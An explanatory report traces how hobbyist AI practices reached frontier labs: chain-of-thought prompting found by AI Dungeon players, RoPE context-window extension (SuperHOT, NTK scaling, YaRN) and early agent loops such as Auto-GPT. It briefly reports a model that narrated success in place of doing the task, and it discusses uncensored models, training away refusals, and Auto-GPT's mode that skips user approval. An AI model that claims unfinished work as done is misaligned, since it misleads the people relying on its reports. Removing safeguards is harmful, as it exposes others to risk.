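# How practices from hobbyist and open-weight AI communities reach regulated frontier labs

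## What counts as a practice moving from hobbyists to a frontier lab

People who work with AI language models pick up practices from one another, such as ways of phrasing a request, programs that let a model work unattended for hours, and methods for changing what a model will and won't write. Some of these practices appeared first among hobbyists and independent developers, who post their work on public forums and have almost no outside oversight. They later appeared in the products of the largest AI companies, which are subject to laws and to their own published commitments. This order doesn't prove that the companies learned the practices from hobbyists, because groups working with the same kind of model often find the same technique independently.

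### Models, and what people do to them

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for policymakers, describes a scale of access that runs from models outsiders cannot access to models released with all their training data and code. Much of what people call "open source" AI is less open than that. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have licence restrictions and come without their training code. A developer also cannot undo publication, because copies on private machines remain after a hosting site takes a model down, and the developer cannot push a fix to them.

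Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Companies use it, among other things, to train models to refuse requests the developer considers harmful, but it can also make a model refuse less. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered after release so that it rarely refuses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It doesn't require changing the weights, so it can work on closed models too.

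Refusals matter more as a safeguard in open-weight models than in closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute explains that monitoring, automatic filters and banning users all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training remains in the published model, but anyone who has the weights can try to train it away.

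An ordinary chatbot answers once and waits for the user. An agent loop is a program that repeatedly gives a model its goal and latest results, then carries out the action the model chooses, until a stopping condition is met. If the goal is to repair a piece of software, the model might choose a file to open, read its contents, and propose an edit. The program makes the edit and runs the tests, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Some programs also show permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. A simple loop needs only a modest amount of ordinary code and no access to the model's weights, so a hobbyist can build one around a commercial model, which means that hobbyist practice includes more than work with open-weight models.

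### The two sides

In this report, a frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models and is subject to AI safety laws, its own published safety commitments, or both. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 add legal duties.

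Hobbyists gather in lightly governed venues, which are forums, model hosts and code repositories where people share AI models and methods with little review by a company or regulator. Hugging Face is the leading host for models and datasets, and GitHub is the leading host for code. r/LocalLLaMA is a section of the discussion site Reddit for people who run models on their own machines, and 4chan is a message board whose users post anonymously. Independent developers, who build and release tools without an employer behind the project, use all of these. Hugging Face and GitHub still have terms of service and can remove models modified for harmful purposes.

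Frontier labs and the open-weight world overlap. Meta is a frontier lab, and it also released the Llama models that r/LocalLLaMA is named after. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Microsoft has its own frontier safety framework and owns GitHub. So an idea from the open-weight world may come from a very large company, and hobbyists do only some of the work there.

Hobbyists can work with models close to what the frontier labs were selling several months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, August 2026) reports a British government estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

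### What r/LocalLLaMA does, and why

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of one of these communities. It covers posts and comments on r/LocalLLaMA from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025, a period that opens with Meta's first LLaMA model and closes with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the best closed ones. The dataset contains 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, excluding bot posts, one-word replies and deleted material.

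There were too many posts to read closely, so the researchers used software to sort them into 56 topics by similarity of content. They kept 23 topics that were relevant to their questions and sampled the posts with the most comments. The first author then read and labelled the discussions, and the team met regularly to debate the labels. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. Either way, the sample is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the posts and favours the busiest threads. Reddit's users also skew young and male. The study is good evidence of which motives exist in the community, but much weaker evidence of how common each one is.

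A recurring motive in the threads is control over one's own setup. One member complained that unannounced changes to a commercial service had broken working projects. Another used models in therapy and needed patients' words to stay on a local machine. Cost also favored running models locally, at least for bulk work. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) took $20 of electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider.

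Members also resented the safety filters on commercial models, which they called paternalistic. One compared a restricted model to a knife too dull to cut. They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things, and some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to pornography. Safety researchers usually list removable safeguards among the drawbacks of open release, but for these users they are a reason to download the model.

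Uncensored models were a small part of what forum members discussed in the threads Lee and colleagues coded, and most of the discussion would not concern a regulator. The researchers applied the label "tinkerability", their word for building tools and learning by experiment, 284 times, compared with 144 for cost, 129 for privacy, 42 for "roleplay" and 34 for "censorship". They picked threads for their bearing on openness and adoption, so these counts are not shares of the whole forum, but the gap is wide enough to matter.

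The study describes how members develop these tools without anyone coordinating the work. Someone posts something useful but incomplete, others point out what it lacks, and a few of them supply it. One member released a fine-tuned model and a new training method but could not afford to train larger versions, so other members donated computing power and produced versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. When updates to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, kept breaking people's setups, an experienced member copied the code and built a more stable variant, KoboldCpp.

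Community members conceded that commercial models were generally more capable and, for very long inputs, cheaper to use. In a thread of wishes for the next version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, people asked for better support for languages other than English, user-defined personas and looser content filters. The thread is evidence that hobbyists wanted these changes, but not that Google acted on their requests.

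### A general claim without a citation

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that techniques and risk-mitigation practices developed around open-weight models are "frequently adopted by proprietary developers". The report's advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, so this looks like an authoritative answer to the whole question.

The sentence has no citation, although a remark about the benefits of open-weight models two sentences earlier has seventeen. It also has no example or count to show what "frequently" means. According to its second half, improvements in closed systems often inform open research, so influence runs both ways and a resemblance between the two sides does not show which one copied the other. The term "open-weight" also covers Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as individual hobbyists.

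The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months later, does not repeat the claim in its chapter on open-weight models. The closest it comes is a discussion of methods for making open models resist tampering, some of which OpenAI used for its own open-weight release. The discussion credits these methods to researchers and does not mention hobbyists.

Lee and colleagues make a similar claim, also without documentation. They write that companies have already taken tools like llama.cpp into commercial pipelines, but they name no company and cite no source. They do document that at least one prominent person inside a frontier lab was reading r/LocalLLaMA. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that only two evaluations of language models deserved much trust, and that one of them was the subreddit's comments section. The general claim may still be true, and people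 in the field may think it too obvious to need a citation, but it is not enough to settle any particular case.

### Four tests

A particular case needs evidence of four kinds.

1. The hobbyist use came first, and a dated post, release or piece of code shows it.
2. A document connects the two sides: a citation, a hire, a notice in the product.
3. No independent source explains the lab's use equally well.
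4. Someone can say what changed on the way.

Dates are the easiest evidence to find, but they are biased toward hobbyists. A forum member posts a discovery the same day, while a lab may use the same thing privately for a year before a paper or a product reveals it. The public record therefore gives the order of disclosure, which may differ from the order of invention. It also matters which version of a practice a date refers to, because an early experiment with a rough version does not establish priority for the version that everyone later used.

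Some documents are stronger evidence of borrowing than others. A citation that names the idea is better evidence than a hire, which proves contact but doesn't show what the new employee brought along. Borrowed code is easier to trace than a borrowed technique, because many open-source licences require anyone who redistributes the code to keep the original author's notice. A technique such as a way of wording a prompt has no licence, so a missing document is weaker evidence against borrowing than it would be for code.

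The hardest test for a plausible claim that a lab got a practice from hobbyists is usually ruling out other sources. Academic researchers may have published the idea, the lab's own staff may already have been heading toward it, or paying customers may have asked for it. The more obvious the idea, the less an earlier forum post proves. Nobody outside the lab can fully rule out other sources, because its staff may have described the idea in an unpublished memo.

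Describing the change depends more on the kind of contact between hobbyists and the lab than on proof that contact occurred. A lab may release a hobbyist's program nearly unchanged, or it may first add an activity log, a spending cap and a list of forbidden actions. These are different events even when the citation is the same.

A case that meets all four tests is a transfer. A case with clear dates but no document is at best a probable transfer. If the practice could just as well have come from another source, it is unclear whether a transfer happened.

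### Absorbing, filtering, normalizing

Suppose the members of a forum write a small program that boils a day's conversation down to a page of notes, so that a model can pick up the work next morning, and a lab builds the same program into its app. The lab has absorbed the practice: it has taken over the working core as its own method, test or product. (The example is invented, as are the next two.)

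A frontier lab filters a practice when it blocks it or accepts it only in part, with limits or for selected users. For example, if hobbyists connected models to cheap laboratory robots, a lab could filter the practice by forbidding the connection outright, or by offering it only to universities it has vetted, with a list of chemicals the robot may not handle.

To normalize a practice is to treat it as ordinary or default after earlier treating it as a lapse or a danger. Suppose a lab warns customers in its manual never to let a model grade its own work. Hobbyists do it anyway because it saves time, and nothing visibly goes wrong. Two years later, the lab's product has the model grade its own work as standard, and the lab has removed the warning from the manual.

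These outcomes can occur together, because absorbing and filtering concern what happens to the practice, while normalizing concerns the standard people judge it by. The lab absorbed the notes program but had nothing to normalize, because the program never worried anyone. The lab could offer the robot connection only to vetted universities at first and open it to every customer three years later, which would be filtering followed by normalizing. A lab that tests its own model against a hobbyist's jailbreak has absorbed the jailbreak as a test but still regards it as a danger. Regulators can do these things too. For example, a regulator that stops asking about a practice it once warned against has helped to normalize the practice without using it.

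### Two theories that expect different things

In *Democratizing Innovation*, the economist Eric von Hippel (2005) argues that users, the people or firms that expect to benefit from using a product, are the first to develop many and perhaps most new products. Manufacturers, who expect to benefit from selling them, follow. His opening example is windsurfing. In Hawaii in 1978, riders competing to jump higher kept losing their boards in mid-air. Larry Stanley remembered an experimental board with footstraps and tried jumping with it. Within a couple of days, others in a group of about ten had various straps on their boards, and by 1998 a large fraction of the boards on sale used innovations such users had developed.

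Von Hippel's explanation is that users know their needs in detail, manufacturers know their technology, and both kinds of knowledge are hard to transfer. Users therefore tend to invent things that do something new, while manufacturers tend to improve things whose purpose people already understand. The most productive inventors are "lead users", who have a need before the rest of the market and stand to gain a lot from a solution. They often give their inventions away, because they can rarely keep them secret and because others improve what they can see. In the studies he draws on, between 10 and nearly 40 per cent of users had developed or modified a product, though about half of those studies did not set out to measure a representative rate.

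r/LocalLLaMA fits this account well, and Lee and colleagues themselves describe its members in von Hippel's terms. It fits less well at the bottom of the stack. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so hobbyists depend on companies for the thing they modify, rather as windsurfers might design a board but leave the factory to somebody else.

For AI, the theory predicts that companies will absorb hobbyists' practices. Hobbyists improvise something and it catches on. Companies may then discover, polish and capitalize on it, according to the summary of von Hippel's view in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The User Innovation Revolution*. The theory also predicts a poor paper trail. Von Hippel reports that when lead users' inventions reach a manufacturer's product line, they typically arrive late and unsystematically, for example because a salesperson noticed a promising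 prototype while visiting a customer. This is a reason not to treat a missing document as disproof that a practice moved this way, though it doesn't justify assuming that the document once existed.

The windsurfers mostly risked their own feet and boards, but somebody who strips the refusals from a model, or lets an agent loose on the internet, may put other people at risk. A theory built on what users gain is less helpful in these cases. The sociologist Diane Vaughan starts from losses in *System Effects*, which examines NASA's two space shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Her concept of the normalization of deviance describes how an organization gradually comes to accept as normal what it once saw as a departure from safe performance.

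Challenger's booster rockets relied on rubber seals called O-rings, which hot gas had been damaging for years. Engineers investigated the damage, applied a fix, and saw the shuttle return safely. Vaughan describes how the warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the warnings became routine, and a repeating pattern of damage looked like a machine behaving as predicted. Reviewers judged new damage against what had already been accepted, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers advised against flying below 53°F on the eve of the launch. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

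Vaughan found people following the rules, although she had expected to find managers breaking them. The slide also continued because schedules and budgets left no room to thoroughly study a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and because oversight officials depended on the project's own engineers for information. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has since applied the concept to AI agents.

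Vaughan's account needs some stretching to cover hobbyists, because NASA had a written standard to drift away from and a forum has none. The standard that matters is the lab's, but a forum can supply a large stock of apparently harmless experience, collected by people with no duty to report when it went badly. Von Hippel would expect a lab to adopt a practice because it is useful, while Vaughan's account suggests that the lab's objection would fade because nothing terrible has happened yet. Outsiders may be unable to tell which of these happened, since they may see the same product launch either way.

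A lab may be right to relax a rule if the original fear was exaggerated. Its stated reason for dropping the objection can help show whether the change was justified. New tests or a new safeguard would suggest that its staff had learned something about the risk. If the only reason is that people have been doing it for a while without trouble, the lab is using the same reasoning that NASA wrongly relied on.

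## Step-by-step prompting and longer context windows, 2020–2025

The two earliest cases are technical. No lab had warned that it was dangerous for models to show their working or read longer texts, and none had forbidden it, so there were no objections that experience could weaken. The remaining, simpler question is whether the labs got these ideas from hobbyists or would have had them anyway.

### Arithmetic in a fantasy game

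AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton launched the game in 2019, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, and its maker added a content filter in 2021. By the summer of 2020, paying players could use a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020) recommended the subscription, at $10 a month with a free trial week, to anyone who wanted to experiment with GPT-3.

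In July 2020, players comparing notes on 4chan and elsewhere noticed that GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when they asked for the answer outright, but could solve them if they set up a scene in which a character worked through the problem aloud. The main account is *Inner Monologue* (2021) by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who also featured the discovery on a page about GPT-3. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the threads. In one, players put their questions to Holo, a wise wolf from a series of Japanese novels. Another used Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The most firmly dated sources are two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, who wrote in the second that teaching GPT-3 to loop through candidate answers and check them also seemed to work.

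For example, if the player asks only for the answer to 47 × 36, the model has to produce 1,692 in one step. A character who explains the calculation might instead say that 40 × 30 is 1,200, 7 × 30 is 210, 40 × 6 is 240, and 7 × 6 is 42, which add up to 1,692. Each step is easy, and its result stays in the text, where the model can read it while writing the next line.

This helps because GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token and has no scratch memory besides the text. Gwern suggests that it therefore has to use its own output as working memory. It rarely does so unprompted because people rarely wrote out their steps in the texts it learned from, so the most likely continuation of an arithmetic problem is a guess at the answer. A scene with a character who explains things makes written steps a likely continuation too.

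Gwern also offers a toy calculation of the gain. If a model gets each step right with probability P, it solves an n-step problem with probability P<sup>n</sup>. The multiplication above has five steps, counting the addition, so the model succeeds 59 per cent of the time at 90 per cent accuracy per step and 95 per cent of the time at 99 per cent. Smaller steps are easier, so breaking up the task raises P, and a small rise in P can greatly improve the overall success rate. Gwern guesses that achieving the same improvement through scaling alone might take more than a tenfold increase in scale. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches one, so it explains why the trick could work but doesn't measure how well it does.

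The trick was also unreliable. One experimenter offered an AI Dungeon character $1,000 to learn to balance brackets. Instead of balancing them, the model mostly narrated success, writing something like "the character writes the answer on a blackboard, and you see that it is correct." The players ran no controlled comparisons, and people tend to post screenshots of what worked.

### From a prompt to a trained habit

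Zach Robertson described a more careful experiment in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. Robertson used AI Dungeon to ask GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers in two repeated steps, then ran two copies of the model, one to take the next number off the list and one to keep the running total. Robertson disclosed when an answer had needed a second try, called the idea unoriginal, and claimed only to know of no earlier implementation. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless reply and was advised to keep talking to the model and correct it.

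The idea then turned up elsewhere. In 2020 a Hacker News user called blixt reported that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. According to Gwern, EleutherAI, an open research group that trains open-weight models, also discovered the technique, followed by several academic groups. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues published the "scratchpad" paper, *Show Your Work*, in which they trained language models to write out the intermediate steps of a computation before its result.

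Google's paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* came out in January 2022 and gave the technique the name that stuck. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few problems with worked solutions into the prompt, and the model imitated the format on a new problem. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that telling the model to think step by step helped even without worked examples, which is closer to what the players had done. Unlike the players in the forum threads, the researchers ran the same prompts over whole benchmarks and counted the right answers.

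Developers then moved from prompting models to write out their reasoning to training them on written-out reasoning, which Gwern writes had become standard by 2023. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) describes a user typing in a competition maths problem and watching lines of "thinking" scroll past for a dozen seconds before the answer appeared. DeepSeek-R1 followed in early 2025 with published weights. The essay traces both models to four years of work on getting models to write out their steps, and argues that neither invented reasoning.

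A player in 2020 had to prompt the model to write out its working every time, whereas a reasoning model does so by default. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents the company's two open-weight releases of August 2025, reports how much the extra writing improves results. Users can set these models' reasoning to low, medium or high, and higher settings produce longer written reasoning. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, the larger model scored 50.4 per cent on low, 80.0 on medium and 92.5 on high, without tools. The smaller model wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on average.

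In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which treats the nature of this "reasoning" as far from settled. Some of the models' working may be disappearing from view again. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

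### Did the labs get it from 4chan?

Alex Reisner brought the story to a general audience in The Atlantic in April 2026, under the title *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'*. Reisner summarized the industry as "just copying a trick that was invented by gamers on 4chan". The evidence that the gamers were first is much better than the evidence that the industry copied them.

Some retellings get the dates wrong. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates the discovery to 2022 and Google's paper to January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* also dates the discovery to 2022. Both read like machine-written versions of The Atlantic's article. A discovery in 2022 would have come after the scratchpad paper and no earlier than the month Google's paper actually appeared, so the players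 would not have been first. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a machine summary of the same article, keeps the date of July 2020. It adds that Robertson is now a doctoral student at Stanford and seems to remember little about the discovery.

With the right date, the players were about eighteen months ahead of Google's paper. On the public record, they found that a general-purpose language model would write out its working if the user worded the request well, though nobody had trained it to do so, and that its answers improved. The broader idea of a machine that writes out its working was older. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, published by Wang Ling and colleagues in 2017, describes systems that learn to solve algebra word problems and explain the solutions.

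There is little evidence that the idea went from the players to Google. Gwern, who has collected more of the early material than anyone and thinks the players deserve credit, names no citation, hire or correspondence between them and Google's researchers. Gwern says the later groups "rediscovered" the idea, but puts the word in quotation marks, which suggests some doubt about how independent they were.

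People in the field disagree about this. Those who think the idea came from the players say they heard the story from several sources, all pointing to AI Dungeon, and that the idea then stayed within a small circle for a long time before labs began to train models on it. This is decent evidence that the players were well known among enthusiasts, but weaker evidence about where Google got the idea, because people can repeat a true story about who was first without knowing where a particular team got its idea.

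The sceptics reply that anyone who wanted a model to do maths would try having it write out the steps, as teachers have told pupils to do for generations. They say people inside the labs had discussed the idea many times, and it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. Gwern's own account supports them, since the effect seems to appear only in models above roughly 80 billion parameters, and hardly anybody had a model that large before GPT-3. Once such models existed, several groups should have found the trick within a couple of years of one another, whether or not they were in contact. OpenAI's staff also had GPT-3 before any player did. In 2021 the company published work on grade-school maths problems, for which it had collected solutions written out in sentences.

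The labs are therefore at least as likely to have rediscovered step-by-step reasoning independently as to have borrowed it from the players. It became a central part of how the labs train and sell models, but no one has documented that they copied it.

### SuperHOT and the 2,048-token limit

The second case begins with erotic fiction and is much better documented than the first. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. For Meta's first LLaMA model, released in early 2023, that was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words of English. Once a story runs longer than that, its beginning no longer fits in the window.

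A pseudonymous developer, kaiokendev, was then making SuperHOT, a fine-tune of LLaMA for fiction with a focus on sexual content. Kaiokendev found a way to extend the context window to about 8,000 tokens and described it in online notes titled *Things I'm learning while training superhot*. Kaiokendev fits von Hippel's description of a lead user, because writing long stories required a longer window than most people trying LLaMA in its first months needed.

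To see what kaiokendev changed, it helps to know how LLaMA keeps track of word order. The model decides how much one token should influence another by comparing two lists of numbers, a "query" for one and a "key" for the other. The comparison by itself takes no account of where the tokens stand in the text. Jianlin Su and colleagues solved this with rotary position embedding, usually shortened to RoPE. It divides each list into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. At position m, pair number d turns through m × θ<sub>d</sub>, where

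θ<sub>d</sub> = b<sup>−2d/D</sup>

Here D is the length of the list and b is a constant, normally 10,000. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the shared part of the two rotations cancels, so position affects the result only through the distance m − n.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. With D = 128 there are 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63. The fastest completes a full turn about every six tokens, so it distinguishes nearby positions well. The slowest takes about 54,400 tokens. Training on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens covers less than 4 per cent of the slowest pair's full turn, and longer texts rotate that pair to angles that did not occur in training.

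Position interpolation, kaiokendev's solution, slows every rotation so that the angles stay within the range used in training. It divides every position by s, the new window length divided by the old one, which is equivalent to dividing every frequency θ<sub>d</sub> by s. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens makes s equal to 4, so token 8,000 gets the angles that token 2,000 used to have. The drawback is that the spacing between neighbouring tokens also shrinks to a quarter of what it was, and the model needs some fine-tuning to adjust. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, this normally takes one to ten billion tokens, and the resulting model does slightly worse on short texts.

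Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same method in 2023. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's work and the SuperHOT work as concurrent. Taken alone, this would be another case of two groups finding the same thing at once, since Meta did not need the SuperHOT notes to extend its own model's context window.

### A change of base on Reddit

A Reddit user called bloc97 then claimed in a post that context windows could reach 8,000 tokens or more without fine-tuning. Bloc97 started from a theoretical result about neural networks, part of neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory. Networks have trouble learning fine detail from an input with few dimensions, such as a single position number, unless its encoding contains high frequencies. Position interpolation lowers all the frequencies equally, including the high ones that distinguish neighbouring tokens. This makes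 those tokens harder to tell apart, even though the high frequencies did not cause the problem with longer windows.

"NTK-aware" scaling slows the slow hands and leaves the fast ones nearly alone. It does this with a single change, replacing the constant b with a larger one:

b′ = b · s<sup>D/(D−2)</sup>

For b = 10,000, D = 128 and s = 4, the exponent is 128/126 and b′ is about 40,900. The fastest pair (d = 0) keeps the same speed, because any base raised to the power of zero is 1. The slowest pair (d = 63) has a frequency equal to the base raised to the power −126/128. This cancels the 128/126 exponent in the formula, so the frequency is divided by exactly 4. The pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts. The table shows how many tokens each pair needs for one full turn.

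| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (d = 0) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Middle (d = 32) | 628 | 2,513 | about 1,270 |
| Slowest (d = 63) | about 54,400 | about 217,600 | about 217,600 |

EleutherAI reports that changing the base worked better than position interpolation on long texts without fine-tuning, but worse after it. Some of the middle pairs still turn past the angles they reached in training. Users also had to find the best base by trial and error, because the formula gave only a rough guide.

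Another Reddit user, emozilla, proposed recalculating s as the text grows. While the text fits in the original window, s stays at 1 and the model behaves as before. Once the text exceeds the window, s becomes the text's current length divided by the length of the original window, so quality declines gradually instead of collapsing. This version, called "Dynamic NTK", works especially well on models without extra training.

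Companies soon used similar methods. Peng and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Dynamic NTK and that Meta's Code Llama, a model for programming, used NTK-aware scaling with the base raised to one million. Meta called its method "adjusted base frequency", which Peng and colleagues present on their conference poster as another name for NTK-aware scaling.

Bloc97 is one of the people making this identification, so the claim isn't neutral. Meta's staff changed the same constant, but apparently not by bloc97's rule. With D = 128, the Reddit formula gives Meta's base of one million only for a stretch of about 93, an unlikely target. Meta's staff already had position interpolation and could have thought of changing the base themselves, so Code Llama alone would be weak evidence of borrowing.

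### YaRN and OpenAI's model card

The Reddit users then wrote a paper, *YaRN* ("Yet another RoPE extensioN method"). Its first two authors, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, have the handles bloc and emozilla in their contact addresses. Both list their affiliation as Nous Research, a group that builds open-weight models, and one of their co-authors was at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. *YaRN* cites the SuperHOT notes and both Reddit posts, and one of its stated purposes is to give a complete account of methods that had never been formally published.

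YaRN combines two improvements. The first, which bloc97 had originally posted as a proposed code change on GitHub, replaces the single change of base with separate treatment for fast, slow and intermediate pairs. For each pair one counts how many full turns it makes within the original window. For LLaMA models, the authors leave a pair alone if it makes more than 32 turns and slow it by the full factor s if it makes less than one. In between, they use a blend:

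θ′ = (1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ

where γ rises in a straight line from 0 at one turn to 1 at 32 turns. With a window of 2,048 tokens and 64 pairs, the 17 fastest pairs stay as they were, the 23 slowest slow down by the full factor, and the other 24 fall in between. No pair has to turn beyond the angles it met in training, which was the weakness of the Reddit formula.

The second improvement adjusts how sharply the model concentrates its attention. The authors divide the comparison scores by a number t, which they choose so that

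√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1

For a 32-fold stretch, this makes the scores about 1.8 times as large, so the model puts more weight on the best matches. The formula is a curve fitted to results from four sizes of LLaMA, and it worked fairly well on Llama 2 without changes. It adds no running time, because the extra factor can go into the rotation numbers the program calculates in advance.

The YaRN paper tested the method by extending Llama 2, whose window was 4,096 tokens. Training the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions for 400 steps on long extracts from books extended the window to about 64,000 tokens, and another 200 steps extended it to 128,000. The extracts in the second round were still 64,000 tokens long, so the model handled texts twice the length of anything in its fine-tuning data. According to the paper, YaRN needed ten times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier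 methods, and less than about 0.1 per cent of the original training data. Earlier models fine-tuned with position interpolation had begun to degrade when their windows were extended more than about eightfold.

These results show that the method takes little compute, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model uses a long text. The main measures were perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token, and whether the model could find a password hidden in a long document. A model can do well on both and still misunderstand a long novel.

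In one sentence of its gpt-oss model card, which is mostly about capability and safety testing, OpenAI reports that it used rotary position embeddings and extended the context window to 131,072 tokens "using YaRN", with a numbered reference. That is 64 times the window kaiokendev started with. YaRN applies to only half of the attention layers, because the others attend to just 128 tokens at a time and don't need it.

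The chain of documents is short and complete. OpenAI cites *YaRN*, which cites the Reddit posts and the SuperHOT notes, and two of the Reddit posters wrote *YaRN*. OpenAI's engineers could have devised another way to extend the context window, and perhaps had done so for other models, but they used YaRN and named it. The model card covers two open-weight models from August 2025, so it doesn't show what OpenAI's closed models use or whether labs still chose YaRN for models they released in 2026.

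### The two cases under the four tests

| Test | Step-by-step prompting | Longer context windows |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists came first | Yes for prompting, July 2020; no for machine-written explanations, 2017 | Yes for NTK-aware scaling and YaRN; Meta found position interpolation concurrently |
| A document connects the two sides | Gwern names none | OpenAI cites YaRN, which cites the hobbyists |
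| No independent source explains it equally well | Fails: the idea is obvious and labs were already working on maths | Met for YaRN in gpt-oss; not for Code Llama |
| What changed on the way | A coaxed performance became a trained default | A fix for long fiction became a general method with fitted constants |

OpenAI's use of YaRN in gpt-oss is a full transfer of the practice. SuperHOT's maker wanted a longer window because of the model's sexual content, but that content formed no part of the mathematics, so OpenAI had nothing to filter out and could use the formula without taking a position on erotica. By the time OpenAI adopted it, the method had also been through a research paper and a conference presentation, so the engineers who used it may never have heard of SuperHOT.

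The paper also accounts for much of the difference in evidence between the two cases. Researchers routinely cite papers but seldom cite anonymous message boards. Bloc97 and emozilla turned their posts into a paper that labs could cite, whereas the 4chan players left screenshots. The first case may therefore look weaker partly because its inventors published nothing under their names. If bloc97 had stopped at the Reddit post, the best evidence from a frontier lab would be Meta's choice of one million as a base in Code Llama, and the second case would be nearly as uncertain as the first.

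## Agent loops from Auto-GPT to an official plugin, 2023–2025

At the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, two outsiders published programs that let the model set its own next task. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a software company in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT on GitHub on 30 March. Around the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm who wrote code on the side, tweeted about a similar prototype, which a friend named BabyAGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Nakajima had seen people treat ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder and wanted to automate the entire company. He was new to GitHub and was surprised when other developers began running his code.

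### How the two programs worked

Nakajima modelled BabyAGI on his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he starts with the first item on his list, adds tasks as they come up, and reorders the list at night. The program does much the same:

1. The user writes an objective, such as a report comparing electric bicycles, and a first task, such as making a to-do list.
2. The program takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model, along with the objective and any earlier results that look relevant.
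3. It stores the model's answer in a database that can find passages by similarity of meaning.
4. It calls the model again, shows it the answer and the remaining tasks, and asks for new ones.
5. A third call puts the list in order of priority, and the program goes back to step 2.

sudoapps, in *Technical dive into AutoGPT*, describes these three calls as three agents, but each is just a prompt with its own instructions. The loop ends when the list is empty, which may never happen if every answer suggests more work. Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, adds that a run can also end on a stop condition.

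Nakajima's first version saved the model's answers as results without acting on them. If the task was to check a shop's prices, the model wrote something about prices without receiving anything from the shop's website. Other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet.

Auto-GPT could carry out actions from the start. The user gave it a role and a few goals, and on each pass the model chose a command from a list, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. The program executed the command and added the result to the next prompt. The user normally had to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that step. The model could end the run with the "task_completed" command when it judged that it had met its goals.

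### What users reported

According to Kahn, people posted videos of BabyAGI finding sales prospects, used Auto-GPT to research products and prepare for podcasts, and got versions of both to write and debug software. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could*, however, found that general-purpose agents could do little beyond making lists, and that getting working code out of BabyAGI took a lot of guidance and trial and error.

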